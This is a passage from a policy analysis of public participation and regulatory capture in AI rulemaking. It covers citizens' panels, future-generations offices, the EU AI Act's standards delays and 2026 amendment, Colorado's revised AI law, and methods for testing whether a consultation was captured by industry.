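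Panels on AI have had less visible influence. In early 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the EU's Council, it chose 60 people by lot to meet over three weekends. Their conclusions were meant to inform the EU's priorities for the next five years. By then, negotiators had already settled the text of the AI Act. The priorities European leaders adopted in June were so general that it is impossible to tell which of the panel's recommendations, if any, made a difference.

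A panel of 60 can also miss small groups. If 1% of the population has a rare disability that an AI system handles badly, there is about a 55% chance that a purely random panel of that size will include none of them. Most people invited decline, and matching the volunteers to the population by age and education doesn't correct for their greater interest in the subject. An agency that knows who is most exposed to a risk should seek them out and hear them as witnesses.

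AI companies have sponsored larger exercises. Meta and a Stanford laboratory ran a deliberative poll in 2023 with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants generally accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users know they are talking to a machine. In 2025 the laboratory announced a forum on AI agents with several technology companies as sponsors. The companies remained free to use or ignore the results.

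Anthropic gave a clearer account of what it adopted. In 2023, with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked a broadly representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model. They took part online, with no organised discussion. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. An experimental model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's, and performed about as well on language and mathematics. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people in 2025 about how its models should behave, then changed some of its published rules and declined to change others.

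These are real changes, but the companies chose the questions. They asked people how a chatbot should talk, but not whether a company should release a more powerful model.

Governments can also disappoint people who give up their weekends to take part. France chose 150 citizens in 2019 to propose climate measures, and President Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". He then rejected some, and others came out much weaker. The participants gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work. Ireland avoided this when its Citizens' Assembly recommended legalising abortion. A parliamentary committee considered the question, and 66% of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. An agency should decide which parts of the rule are still open to change, and promise a written answer to each recommendation, before it invites anyone.

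### Offices for future people

A panel chosen by lot cannot include people who have not been born yet. Wales has tried to fill this gap with a Future Generations Commissioner, created by a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. The commissioner can advise a public body, review its work and make recommendations. The body must take reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to, but the commissioner cannot veto its decisions.

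In the best-known case, the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway that the Welsh government planned to build near Newport at a cost of well over £1 billion. The first minister cancelled it in 2019, although a public inquiry had recommended building it. He cited the cost and the environmental damage, so Howe's objection may have influenced him, or he may have cancelled it anyway. The same year, a judge hearing a challenge to a school closure thought the law was too general and aspirational for a court to enforce in that way.

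Two offices with stronger powers did not last. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could demand information from public bodies and ask for time to comment on bills. Some members came to resent the cost and the interference. Parliament did not appoint a successor when the commissioner's term ended in 2006, and it later abolished the post. In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner who could investigate complaints and intervene in environmental cases. A new constitution that took effect in 2012 merged the office into a general ombudsman's, leaving a deputy with weaker powers.

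Three offices are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary was reorganising many of its institutions at the time. Still, an office that can delay legislation annoys the people who can close it, and future people cannot vote against a government that does. An office that only gives advice is easier to tolerate but also easier to ignore.

### Whether anyone can represent them

People who do not exist yet cannot elect a representative, vote one out, or be asked what they want. In *Representing Future Generations* (2010), the political theorist Dennis Thompson says he thinks democracies are biased towards the present, but he doubts that giving future people their own representatives is the answer. He proposes that the living instead act as trustees of the democratic process and make sure that later citizens have at least as much ability to govern themselves as we do.

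In AI policy, a trustee of this kind would object to decisions that people in 2080 could not reverse, but would not claim to know how much risk those people will accept. A developer that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download cannot get it back, and a later regulator cannot learn from incident reports that an earlier one has destroyed. A reporting deadline that proves too long is a much smaller problem, because the next government can shorten it.

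Thompson's standard may be too weak. Future people could inherit a healthy parliament and a badly polluted country, and their freedom to decide would be worth little if no good options remained. The political theorist Andrew Dobson had earlier made a stronger proposal, that environmental campaigners elect some members of parliament to represent future people. These members would have real power, but they would answer to the campaigners.

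Other theorists question whether representation needs authorisation. Andrew Rehfeld argues that somebody counts as a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. A dictator's ambassador represents a country at the United Nations even though its people never chose the ambassador. Jennifer Rubenstein describes "surrogate accountability", in which a third party punishes an abuse of power on behalf of victims who cannot do it themselves. A court or parliament could similarly dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job.

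These arguments show that an office can represent future people's basic interests, such as not dying in a preventable disaster, but not that those people would approve of its positions. A commissioner's support for an AI rule suggests that officials have considered the long term, but it should not count as acceptance by future people. Many of the people who will live with today's rules in 2080 are already at school, and an agency can at least ask them for their views.

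### Who controls the substitute

All four arrangements depend on a sponsor's money or permission, so the sponsor might capture the body meant to prevent capture. The evidence is mixed. The FTC's groups opposed its staff when the staff changed their minds, which a captured group would not have done. The company forums are more worrying, because a sponsor that chooses the question can get a useful answer without interfering in the discussion. Israel's parliament could leave its commissioner's post empty, so it did not need to influence the commissioner.

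An agency can reduce these risks by separating the people who choose the substitute from the people who write the rule. In Michigan, a five-member board awards the grants, and its members may not have recent financial ties to utilities or belong to groups that apply. An AI agency could do the same and pay for it with a levy on developers, set by law for several years at a time. For a panel, a committee with members from each side could agree on the questions and briefing papers. The agency should publish the funding applications it refuses, as it should for committee seats, so that outsiders can see whether it funds only people who agree with it.

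### Whether lay people can judge technical rules

A random group of citizens cannot tell whether a safety test would detect a dangerous capability in an AI model, but a group paid to take part can hire someone who might. Boyer found that the FTC's funded participants generally performed as competently as those who paid their own way. But this was largely because they were experienced organisations with good lawyers, and so not a sample of the public.

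Lay people do better on questions of value, which most technical rules also raise. For years, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which decides what treatments the health service should offer, ran a Citizens Council of 30 members. The council considered questions such as whether severely ill patients should have priority, while expert committees assessed individual drugs. Texas divided the work similarly, with customers saying what they would pay more for and engineers working out how to supply it.

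In the incident-reporting example, a panel could decide how soon a hospital should be told about a fault in a model it uses, and how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid missing one serious failure. Experts working for the paid groups could then check the draft rule against the panel's answers. The panel should meet again to hear what they found, because a rule can keep the panel's deadline of, say, 24 hours and still define an incident so narrowly that hospitals receive hardly any warnings.

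## Revising rules after they are adopted

A citizens' panel that wins a 24-hour deadline for reporting AI incidents can lose it the following year if the agency reopens the rule. Large developers employ people to attend every round of consultation, while a charity has to find the money each time. If a charity has an 80% chance of being able to take part each year, there is a 67% chance that it will miss at least one of five annual revisions. A developer that attends all five needs only one unopposed round to get a longer deadline. EPA's air-toxics rules, which the agency revised repeatedly and mostly without public comment, suggest the risk is real.

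Closing a rule to revision also has drawbacks. It preserves any mistakes and whatever the best-organised side won in the first round, and a rule written for one generation of AI models may not cover the risks of the next. The EU and Colorado both reopened major AI laws in 2026, before the duties in dispute had applied to anyone.

### How the EU's technical standards are written

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are used for purposes the Act lists, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Others keep a product such as a lift or a medical device safe. Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and let people oversee the system. "Harmonised standards" that fill in the detail are voluntary, but the law presumes that a company following them complies.

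1. The Commission asks two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on a list of subjects.
2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, divides the work among groups of experts nominated by national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN.
3. The experts draft each standard by consensus. National bodies then collect public comments on it and vote.
4. The experts deal with the comments, and the national bodies normally vote again.
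5. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if it is satisfied, lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

Experts usually need an employer to pay for their time, which favours companies. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that criticised the code of practice, reported in early 2025 that just over half of JTC 21's members worked for companies or consultancies.

The Commission made its request in May 2023, 14 months before the Act was published, so the experts started work on duties that lawmakers were still negotiating. They also could not simply copy international standards, because those mostly deal with risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights.

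The experts drafting the harmonised standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's guide to the law's timetable, *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let small groups finish the late drafts and to skip the final vote if the first one went well. This saved time but gave outsiders fewer chances to object. The first harmonised standard, on how providers manage quality, came out in October 2026. The rest were still unfinished, though the main high-risk duties had been due to start on 2 August.

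### Who asked for the delay

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral AI, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause to the EU's AI Act. Sweden's prime minister had already called for a pause. A Commission spokesperson replied that there would be none. In September the Commission asked for evidence on simplifying its digital laws and gave four weeks for responses. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) followed on 19 November. It came with a supporting staff paper but, unlike the original Act, no full impact assessment.

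In the preamble to the adopted amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), European Union lawmakers attributed the changes to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities. They also said that consultations had shown the need for further help with compliance. The table compares the original law with the Commission's proposal and the final text.

| Subject | Original Act | Proposal, November 2025 | Adopted, July 2026 |
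|---|---|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other help was ready, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
| Staff understanding of AI | Companies must do their best to ensure a sufficient level | Governments encourage it | Companies must support it but need not guarantee any level |
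| Registering systems that a provider exempts from the high-risk rules | Required | Abolished | Required, with fewer details |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

Parliament and the member states gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed, but they were stricter than the Commission on the other four subjects. Europe's data protection authorities had objected in January 2026 to the changes on staff understanding and registration. The new ban followed public anger that winter over people using xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs. The revision began as a request for relief, but it also produced a new ban because elected politicians could add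 to it.

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that members of Parliament wanted fixed dates for predictability. The Commission's version would have assured companies that the duties would start only when help was available, but nobody could have planned around an unknown start date. It would also have given some of the people writing the standards a reason to delay.

### Whether companies had a case

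The companies had a good case for some delay. Certain high-risk products need a certificate from an independent body that a government has approved. Where a government had not set up the authority to approve these bodies, a manufacturer could have had a safe product and no legal way to sell it. Other providers could have complied without standards, but would have had to guess what an inspector would accept.

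The amendment also fixed some drafting problems. Under the old definition of a safety component, features that only make a product more convenient could have counted as high-risk. Makers of AI-enabled machinery faced two overlapping sets of safety requirements, and the amendment moved most of these requirements into the machinery law. None of this looks like capture, and the errors would have remained if the rules could not be revised.

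The case for delay is weaker for some of the duties that the amendment postponed. An employer that uses a high-risk system to help choose staff has to tell applicants about it, and it doesn't need a technical standard to do so. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for duties like this one and postponed only those that depended on standards or certificates. Instead, they delayed all the main high-risk duties for listed uses by 16 months.

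The delay will also have permanent effects. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 may therefore never have to meet the duties for that tool. According to the amendment's preamble, protection will not be reduced, but that is hard to reconcile with giving companies 16 more months to launch exempt systems.

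The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Companies that had paid to prepare on time benefited less from it than those that had counted on a delay, and will remember this at the next deadline.

Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act*, press release, 2026). Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) criticises it from the opposite side to the campaigners, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. It calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly bought time. Raposo is right that the duties on providers of high-risk systems are largely intact, so companies will probably ask for more changes before December 2027.

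JTC 21's delay raises the capture question again. Companies that employ much of a committee benefit from working slowly if its lateness becomes the reason to postpone their duties. There is no proof that any company stalled, and the lack of an existing standard to copy explains much of the delay. An agency can remove the incentive to stall by deciding in advance to write the specification itself if the committee misses its deadline. The Act already lets the Commission do this through "common specifications."

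### The advisory forum and the scientific panel

The Act created two permanent bodies that could watch for problems between revisions. One of them, the advisory forum, is meant to represent interests. The Commission appoints its members for two years, up to a maximum of four, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial share, small and large firms. Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, but it writes opinions when the Commission or the member states' AI Board asks for them.

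The scientific panel's experts must be independent of AI providers and publish their interests. The Commission chooses them too, and its 2025 call for applications sought 60 of them. The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a serious risk across the EU. The Office can then investigate the model, but an alert does not start a revision of the law.

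Neither body seems to have been much involved in the amendment. Its preamble lists formal opinions from the European Central Bank, two advisory committees and the data protection authorities, but none from the forum or the panel. A standing body is well placed to object when a revision moves quickly, because no one has to find and brief its members first. The Commission should have to ask both bodies for an opinion on any proposal to loosen the Act, and answer their opinions in public.

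### Colorado's law that never applied

In May 2024 Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI. It required developers and the companies using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. In June the governor, the attorney general and the law's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it before it took effect in February 2026.

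The Colorado General Assembly (2024) had also set up a task force with seats reserved for particular interests, including one for a group representing people who had suffered discrimination by algorithms. Its 26 members, four of them legislators, met six times between August 2024 and January 2025.

The Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) lists everyone who gave a presentation. Companies, investors and trade associations gave 14, and public-interest groups gave five, including one by a university institute on their panel. That ratio of under three to one is much better than the 120 to 1 in EPA's informal contacts, though officials would take most care to appear balanced in public presentations.

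The task force agreed on only a few minor changes. Industry and public-interest groups firmly disagreed about the duty to prevent discrimination, the exemption for small businesses, people's right to appeal, and whether companies should get a chance to correct violations before the state took action. According to the newsletter Byte Back, Rodriguez assured members at the last hearing that the law would eventually be amended. Companies that heard this had little reason to spend money on complying.

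In August 2025, Colorado legislators moved the start of the state's AI law to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law in court, and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's timeline shows that legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, and that the governor signed it on 14 May. The public had 11 days to read the bill before it passed, after two years of argument over the law.

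The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), can be compared with the main changes that industry had asked for. Champoux (2024) presented those changes to the task force in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, on behalf of two technology associations and the state's chamber of commerce.

| Industry's request, December 2024 | The 2026 law |
|---|---|
| Narrow the definitions that decide which systems are covered | Largely granted. The law covers only tools that "materially influence" a decision |
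| Let companies correct violations first | Granted. They get 60 days, until 2030 |
| Stop requiring companies to report their own problems to the attorney general | Granted |
| Replace people's right to appeal with a way to complain to the attorney general | Refused. People can still ask for human review, where "commercially reasonable" |

Legislators also went beyond this list by dropping the duty to prevent discrimination and the requirement to assess a system's impact (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). Ordinary discrimination law still applies. The new law also cancels most contract terms that let a developer or its customer pass on the cost of its own discrimination.

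Colorado's weakened law still gives useful rights to people who receive an unfavorable decision. If an employer's software scores applicants and the score affects who gets the job, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation within 30 days and can ask for a person to review the decision. California's final rules probably don't cover that employer if a manager makes the decision, so Colorado's law may protect this applicant better.

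The narrowing of the duties fits the capture account, and industry's written requests show what it wanted. But xAI's lawsuit threatened to leave Colorado with no law, and critics with paid staff had served on the task force throughout. Whether the 2024 duties were workable can't be settled, because they never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Companies predicted high costs and campaigners predicted discrimination, but legislators had no results to check either prediction against.

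The attorney general must now adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. Business groups sent comments in September 2026, the office published a revised draft on 6 October, and a hearing followed on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft included constructive changes, but asked for at least 12 months to comply with the final rules. The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and that offer does not bind it later. The complaint is fair, because companies can't build a system to meet a rule published a few weeks earlier.

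Critics still took part. EPIC, a privacy group, testified at the same hearing and, with two other groups, asked for stronger rules. But the legislature gave the attorney general's office only $46,190 for the law's first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post. Whoever fills it has to read comments from every side and is unlikely to have time to check the Chamber's claims about cost.

### Designs for the next revision

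Ways of revising rules differ most in what happens if nobody acts. A rule with a fixed review date stays in force unless someone changes it. The date does not prevent earlier changes. The AI Act requires a full evaluation by August 2029 and every four years afterwards, but legislators amended it three years before the first evaluation was due. A review date may not guarantee a review either. Since 1980, American agencies have had to review rules with large effects on small businesses within ten years, but the Government Accountability Office has repeatedly found that they carried out few of these reviews.

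An expiry clause ends a rule unless somebody renews it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and the ban lapsed in 2004 although polls showed that most Americans supported it. Opponents of a rule with an expiry date only need to prevent a vote on renewal, so expiry is a bad choice for safety duties whose beneficiaries are poorly organised.

Colorado used the idea more cleverly, by setting an expiry date for a concession to companies while leaving their duties in place. Companies' 60-day right to correct violations ends on 1 January 2030, and they will have to persuade the legislature if they want to keep it. Each January from 2028, the attorney general must report how many companies were given the chance to correct violations and how many failed to use it. Unfortunately, the reporting duty is in the same subsection and expires with the right, so legislators will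 have two reports before they decide but none showing whether ending the right made any difference.

#### Reopening a rule after incidents

A rule can include a trigger that reopens it when something goes wrong. In aviation, for example, when the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates a crash and recommends a change, the transport department must reply within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board is independent of both the airlines and the officials who write the rules.

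The EU's ban on undressing tools shows that incidents can change AI law without a formal trigger. But the victims were visible and the harm was easy to understand. A formal trigger is more necessary for harms that may never make the news, such as a hiring tool wrongly rejecting older applicants. Responding to such harms also requires data, and the EU's delay will probably hold back reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems until the duties begin. Those reports could provide evidence for keeping the rules.

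A trigger for reopening a rule can fail if companies control the data it depends on. If a rule reopened after ten serious incidents, a developer with nine would be tempted to classify the next one as minor. An agency should also let someone else, such as a public advocate with access to the confidential reports, start a review.

#### The same evidence for loosening and tightening

American courts apply something close to this rule to agencies. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that an agency must give a reasoned explanation for repealing a rule, just as it must for adopting one. The government issued a new requirement the following year. The principle doesn't bind legislatures, and legislatures made both the EU's and Colorado's changes.

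An equal standard can still favour companies because they hold most of the information about both costs and failures. A hospital that was never warned about a failure, for example, may have no evidence to set against a developer's compliance bill. To make the standard fair in practice, a company that asks for a weaker duty should have to hand over its incident records and test results along with its costs. If it cites a missing standard, it should also say which duties it could meet without one.

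An agency could combine these designs for the incident-reporting rule. It could update technical details, such as the reporting form, every year and leave the 24-hour deadline and the definition of an incident unchanged for three years unless a trigger reopens them. Any exemption would expire after two years. The agency would also set aside money for outside groups before each review, because the first round without opposition is most likely to weaken the rule.

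## Testing a consultation for capture

Before an agency reopens a rule, somebody should find out whether the last consultation served the public. Satisfied participants cannot settle that question, and neither can disappointed ones. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, draws on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). She argues that organisations are more likely to call a process captured when they fail to get what they wanted. An evaluator can instead work through five steps:

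1. Write down what the rule should do for the public, before anyone knows the outcome.
2. Record who took part at each stage.
3. Compare what each side requested with the changes in the text.
4. Look for evidence that companies intended a change and worked for it.
5. Estimate what the rule would have said without the consultation.

The first and fifth steps need preparation before the consultation opens, so an agency that waits until the end to bring in an evaluator loses some of the best evidence. Measuring outsider acceptance requires a survey, since none of the steps measures it.

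### Three standards of proof

Carpenter and Moss set three standards for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser should offer a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that others could show to be wrong. The accuser should also show that policy moved away from that interest and towards industry's. Finally, the accuser should provide evidence that industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

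A motive to capture a regulator is weak evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. He wrote that the commission would take the railways' view more as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one interested observer predicted.

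A benefit to industry is weak evidence of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers assumed that established stations had kept out competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a close study of the case found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), a chapter in the same volume, adds that a rule can match industry's wishes because the public interest happens to coincide with them.

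The full test is very hard to meet. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which airlines could serve American routes, comes closest, but even there they find industry's part hard to prove. According to The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, they concede that probably no case meets the test without controversy. An evaluator who insists on full proof will therefore almost never find capture. It is more useful to report how strong the evidence is on each standard and which one remains unproven.

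### Strong and weak capture

Whether capture is strong or weak depends on how much of the rule's net benefit survives. In Moss and Carpenter's formula, B is the rule's benefits, K its costs and C the net loss from capture. The rule is worth having if B − K is at least some minimum, η. Capture is strong if B − K − C is below η, and weak otherwise.

Suppose an incident-reporting rule for AI would bring benefits of €100 million a year and cost €40 million, and η is zero. If developers get the definition of an incident narrowed and this costs the public €30 million, the public is still €30 million better off than with no rule, so the capture is weak. If the loss were €70 million, the public would be €10 million worse off than with no rule, and the capture would be strong.

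Weak capture can still be very expensive. A rule worth €1 billion that loses half its value would count as weakly captured, while a rule worth €5 million that loses €6 million would count as strongly captured. The evaluator should therefore report the size of the loss as well as the label. The label mainly helps decide whether to keep the rule while repairing it. If industry has softened a rule that the public needs, strong capture may call for starting again, as the US Interior Department did when it replaced its offshore drilling regulator after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

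For most AI rules, any figure for B will be a guess. The formula is still useful for ranking provisions, because an evaluator can often tell which change harmed the public most without being able to put a number on the harm.

### Writing the baseline first

In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests defining the public interest by statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. This stops evaluators from using their own preferences instead. But companies lobby legislatures too, and statutes on AI tend to be general, so the agency has to turn the statute into something more specific before its first meeting.

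For the incident rule, the baseline might be that in at least nine cases out of ten, a hospital learns within 24 hours about a serious fault in a model it uses. People can argue that 24 hours is too short, and evidence can later show that the rule missed the baseline. "The rule should promote safe innovation" would be useless as a baseline because almost any text could satisfy it.

People will disagree about the baseline. In *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* (The Regulatory Review), Coglianese observes that the left tends to see capture in weak laws and the right in strict laws that burden small firms. The agency could ask a safety group and a small developer to each write a baseline. If the final text moved away from both, the evaluator would have a strong case that somebody else benefited.

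### Who discussed which duty

The contact ratio is a start, but evaluators also need to know who discussed each obligation. Fan and Yao examined 115 heavily discussed EPA obligations that survived with changes. Organisations, rather than individuals, wrote most of the comments on 87% of the obligations that received minor edits and on 57% of those that changed in substance. The pattern was inconclusive within a single rule, and the researchers had to guess from comment titles who was an organisation. They think the main inequality arises earlier, from differences in who has the resources to find and contest the important obligations.

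When developers were the only group that discussed a duty, the evaluator has no rival requests to compare with theirs. The evaluator should list such duties separately and check them first against the baseline.

### Comparing requests with results

In a hypothetical consultation, industry makes 40 requests about the incident rule and civil society makes 30. The agency grants 18 of industry's requests and 6 of civil society's.

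| Kind of request | Industry | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify the wording | 14 of 20 (70%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Weaken (industry) or strengthen (civil society) a duty | 4 of 20 (20%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| All requests | 18 of 40 (45%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |

The overall gap of 25 points overstates any favouritism towards industry, since it shrinks to 10 points for clarifications and eight for changes of substance. Industry did better mostly because half of its requests were easy to grant. If civil society had asked for the same mix and kept its own success rate for each type of request, it would have had 36% of its requests granted. So about 16 of the 25 points come from what each side asked for, and only nine from how the agency treated similar requests.

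Even those nine points could be due to chance. The agency granted seven of the 45 requests for substantive changes. If it had picked the seven at random, four or more would have come from industry about 37% of the time.

*When Will They Listen?* found that real agencies also grant clarifications more readily than substantive changes. It reports that agencies answer comments on a rule's legal basis in much more detail than other comments but rarely change policy because of them, so a long reply doesn't show that a comment had influence.

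#### What the sorted figures miss

Some clarifications weaken a rule. A developer might ask the agency to "clarify" that an incident means a physical injury, which would exclude a model's leak of patients' records. If four of the 14 clarifications that industry won were of this kind, its success rate for requests to weaken rules would rise from 20% to 33% (8 of 24), nearly three times civil society's 12%. Two readers should therefore sort the requests independently, judging each by its effect and without knowing who sent it. In Fan and Yao's study, two readers who did not see the software's labels agreed on how 144 of 150 obligations had changed.

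The figures also weight every request equally. Suppose the rule would have covered 100 faults a year, and one of the four changes industry won to weaken it excludes 60 of those faults. Civil society may win a shorter deadline for the other 40 and still lose far more than it gains.

Success rates also depend on how people bargain. A company that asks for 20 weakenings hoping to get four has done very well if it gets them, even though its success rate is only 20%. Another company may have settled the main points in private before the first draft, so its written requests cover only extras. Ten trade associations may also send the same request, which could then be counted ten times. *Policy Influence* deals with this by grouping organisations into coalitions and having people judge whether each coalition got the outcome it sought.

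Requests that nobody made are the hardest to count. If the agency had already decided that developers would investigate their own incidents, and consulted only on deadlines and forms, groups that wanted independent investigators might not have bothered to ask. If they had made ten such requests and the agency had refused them all, civil society's success rate on requests to strengthen the rules would be 9% (3 of 35). Industry might have won its most important point when the agency set the agenda, and the table would not show it.

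The evaluator can find such gaps by comparing the opening questions with the statute and with everything the agency refused to discuss. The agency can help by asking each group at the start what it would add to the agenda. Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* uses a similar check, examining whether a draft mentions environmental justice, whether activists raised the subject, and whether the final policy then addressed it. In a random sample of 182 rulemakings, tribal governments and community groups on the front line of pollution were among the least successful organisations.

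### Finding intent and action

Coglianese points out that people can observe lobbying but can only infer influence. The evaluator can still put a company's papers, its meetings and the drafts on one timeline. If a company requested a change in a confidential paper just before that change appeared in the next draft, as happened with discrimination in the EU code, that is better evidence of influence than a general complaint about access.

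Carpenter and Moss describe several ways in which industry might influence officials, and they leave different traces:

- An implicit promise of a job may show up in an official's later career.
- A threat of legal or political retaliation may appear in letters.
- Officials who deal with an industry for years may come to see its problems as the industry does, which might leave no record at all.

Even in the last case, Carpenter and Moss would call it capture only if companies had set out to shape officials' views and the public had lost as a result.

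A decision that favours industry is weaker evidence of capture in AI regulation than in simpler fields. Moss and Carpenter cite work by Nolan McCarty showing that, in complex fields, policy may seem to favour industry even when officials are pursuing the public interest, because they need information that only companies have. The evaluator should therefore check whether officials tested the companies' claims. If a developer said that a safety test takes six months and nobody asked an independent laboratory, officials were at least careless and may have been captured.

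### What the rule would have been otherwise

The best evidence for the last step is a draft that officials write before they meet anyone, then date and seal until the rule is final. Researchers had no such draft for EPA's air rules and have none for the EU code. A sealed draft would take a few weeks to write. Officials may anticipate industry's objections while they write it, so comparing it with the final rule will probably understate industry's influence.

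The changes between the sealed draft and the final rule reflect both learning and lobbying, and the evaluator needs the baseline to tell them apart. Suppose the sealed draft gives developers 12 hours to report and the final rule gives them the 24 they asked for. If reports made within 12 hours would mostly be false alarms, the longer deadline brings the rule closer to what hospitals need, and the public benefits from industry's request.

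Coglianese also points out the difficulty of choosing which alternative to compare a rule with. If lobbying cuts the rule's cost from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, the industry is better off than it would have been without lobbying, but worse off than with no rule. The public may also have gained, if the original costs were grossly out of proportion to the benefits.

To estimate what a final rule would have contained without the consultation, an evaluator can ask officials what they had planned, look at similar rules elsewhere, and check whether duties that drew little comment also changed. About half of those duties in Fan and Yao's sample did, so a change that follows a request is weak evidence of influence unless it matches the request.

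### Why software finds weak links

Tran and colleagues report that researchers who use software to analyse comments in bulk have found only weak links between the changes people ask for and the text agencies adopt. This may be because comments have little effect, but there are other explanations.

Early studies looked for words that comments and rules had in common. *Tracing Influence at Scale* (2023) calls this a noisy measure that is difficult to verify. A hospital might write two pages about patients harmed by late warnings, and the agency might respond by changing "72" to "24" in the rule, so the comment and the change would share hardly any words. The paper proposes matching comments to the agency's replies instead, since these show whether it accepted the point.

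Spangher and colleagues have since made such matches on a large scale. When an agency agreed with a comment, the comment's wording entered the rule 74% of the time, compared with under 3% when the agency disagreed. An evaluator can therefore reasonably start from the agency's own replies. But human checkers confirmed only 80% of a sample of cases that the software had labelled as direct borrowing. One of the matching models also did very badly at six agencies, including the FDA, where the researchers had at most 25 true matches to test it on. An apparent lack of influence there may be due to a fault in the software.

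Opposing requests can also hide each other's effects. If developers ask for a longer deadline, hospitals ask for a shorter one and the agency changes nothing, a study will record two failures, although each side may have blocked the other. This might help explain why Fan and Yao found similar rates of change for obligations with at least one opponent (62%) and at least one supporter (68%).

Some commenters are not mainly trying to change the text. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organised groups submit massive comments that seem intended to pack the record for a later lawsuit. Such a comment can serve its purpose even if the agency rejects every point. Any study that starts with the comments also misses influence before the proposal or during White House review.

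A weak association across thousands of rules therefore does not show that a particular consultation was free of capture. Two people could read 70 requests and trace them through the drafts in a few days, and their findings would be more reliable.

### Scoring consultations on paper

Coglianese says no index rates American agencies for capture. Carpenter would like an executive order to set clear criteria for such an index, but he is unsure who could apply them. Inspectors general, who investigate agencies from within the government, have the right powers but may be too busy. Universities depend on money from governments and companies. An evaluator should at least disclose its funding sources.

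Several frameworks compare governments' AI policies more broadly. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) covers seven countries, including China, India and the United States, as well as the EU. It ties each score to a provision in an official document and records what evidence is missing, which is a good practice to copy. It assesses what a policy provides on paper and does not estimate enforcement or results.

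Scores of this kind can show that a consultation channel exists, but not whether it gives anyone influence. The EU's code of practice was formally open to comment in every round, but an evaluator would need other evidence to learn how much more often companies met the drafters. To measure influence, a framework would need to record who used each channel, what they asked for and what changed.

### Warning signs

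An agency that lacks the resources for a full evaluation can look for the signs below. Each has an innocent explanation, so one alone proves little. Several signs involving the same duty justify a full evaluation, especially if the agency cannot produce the records.

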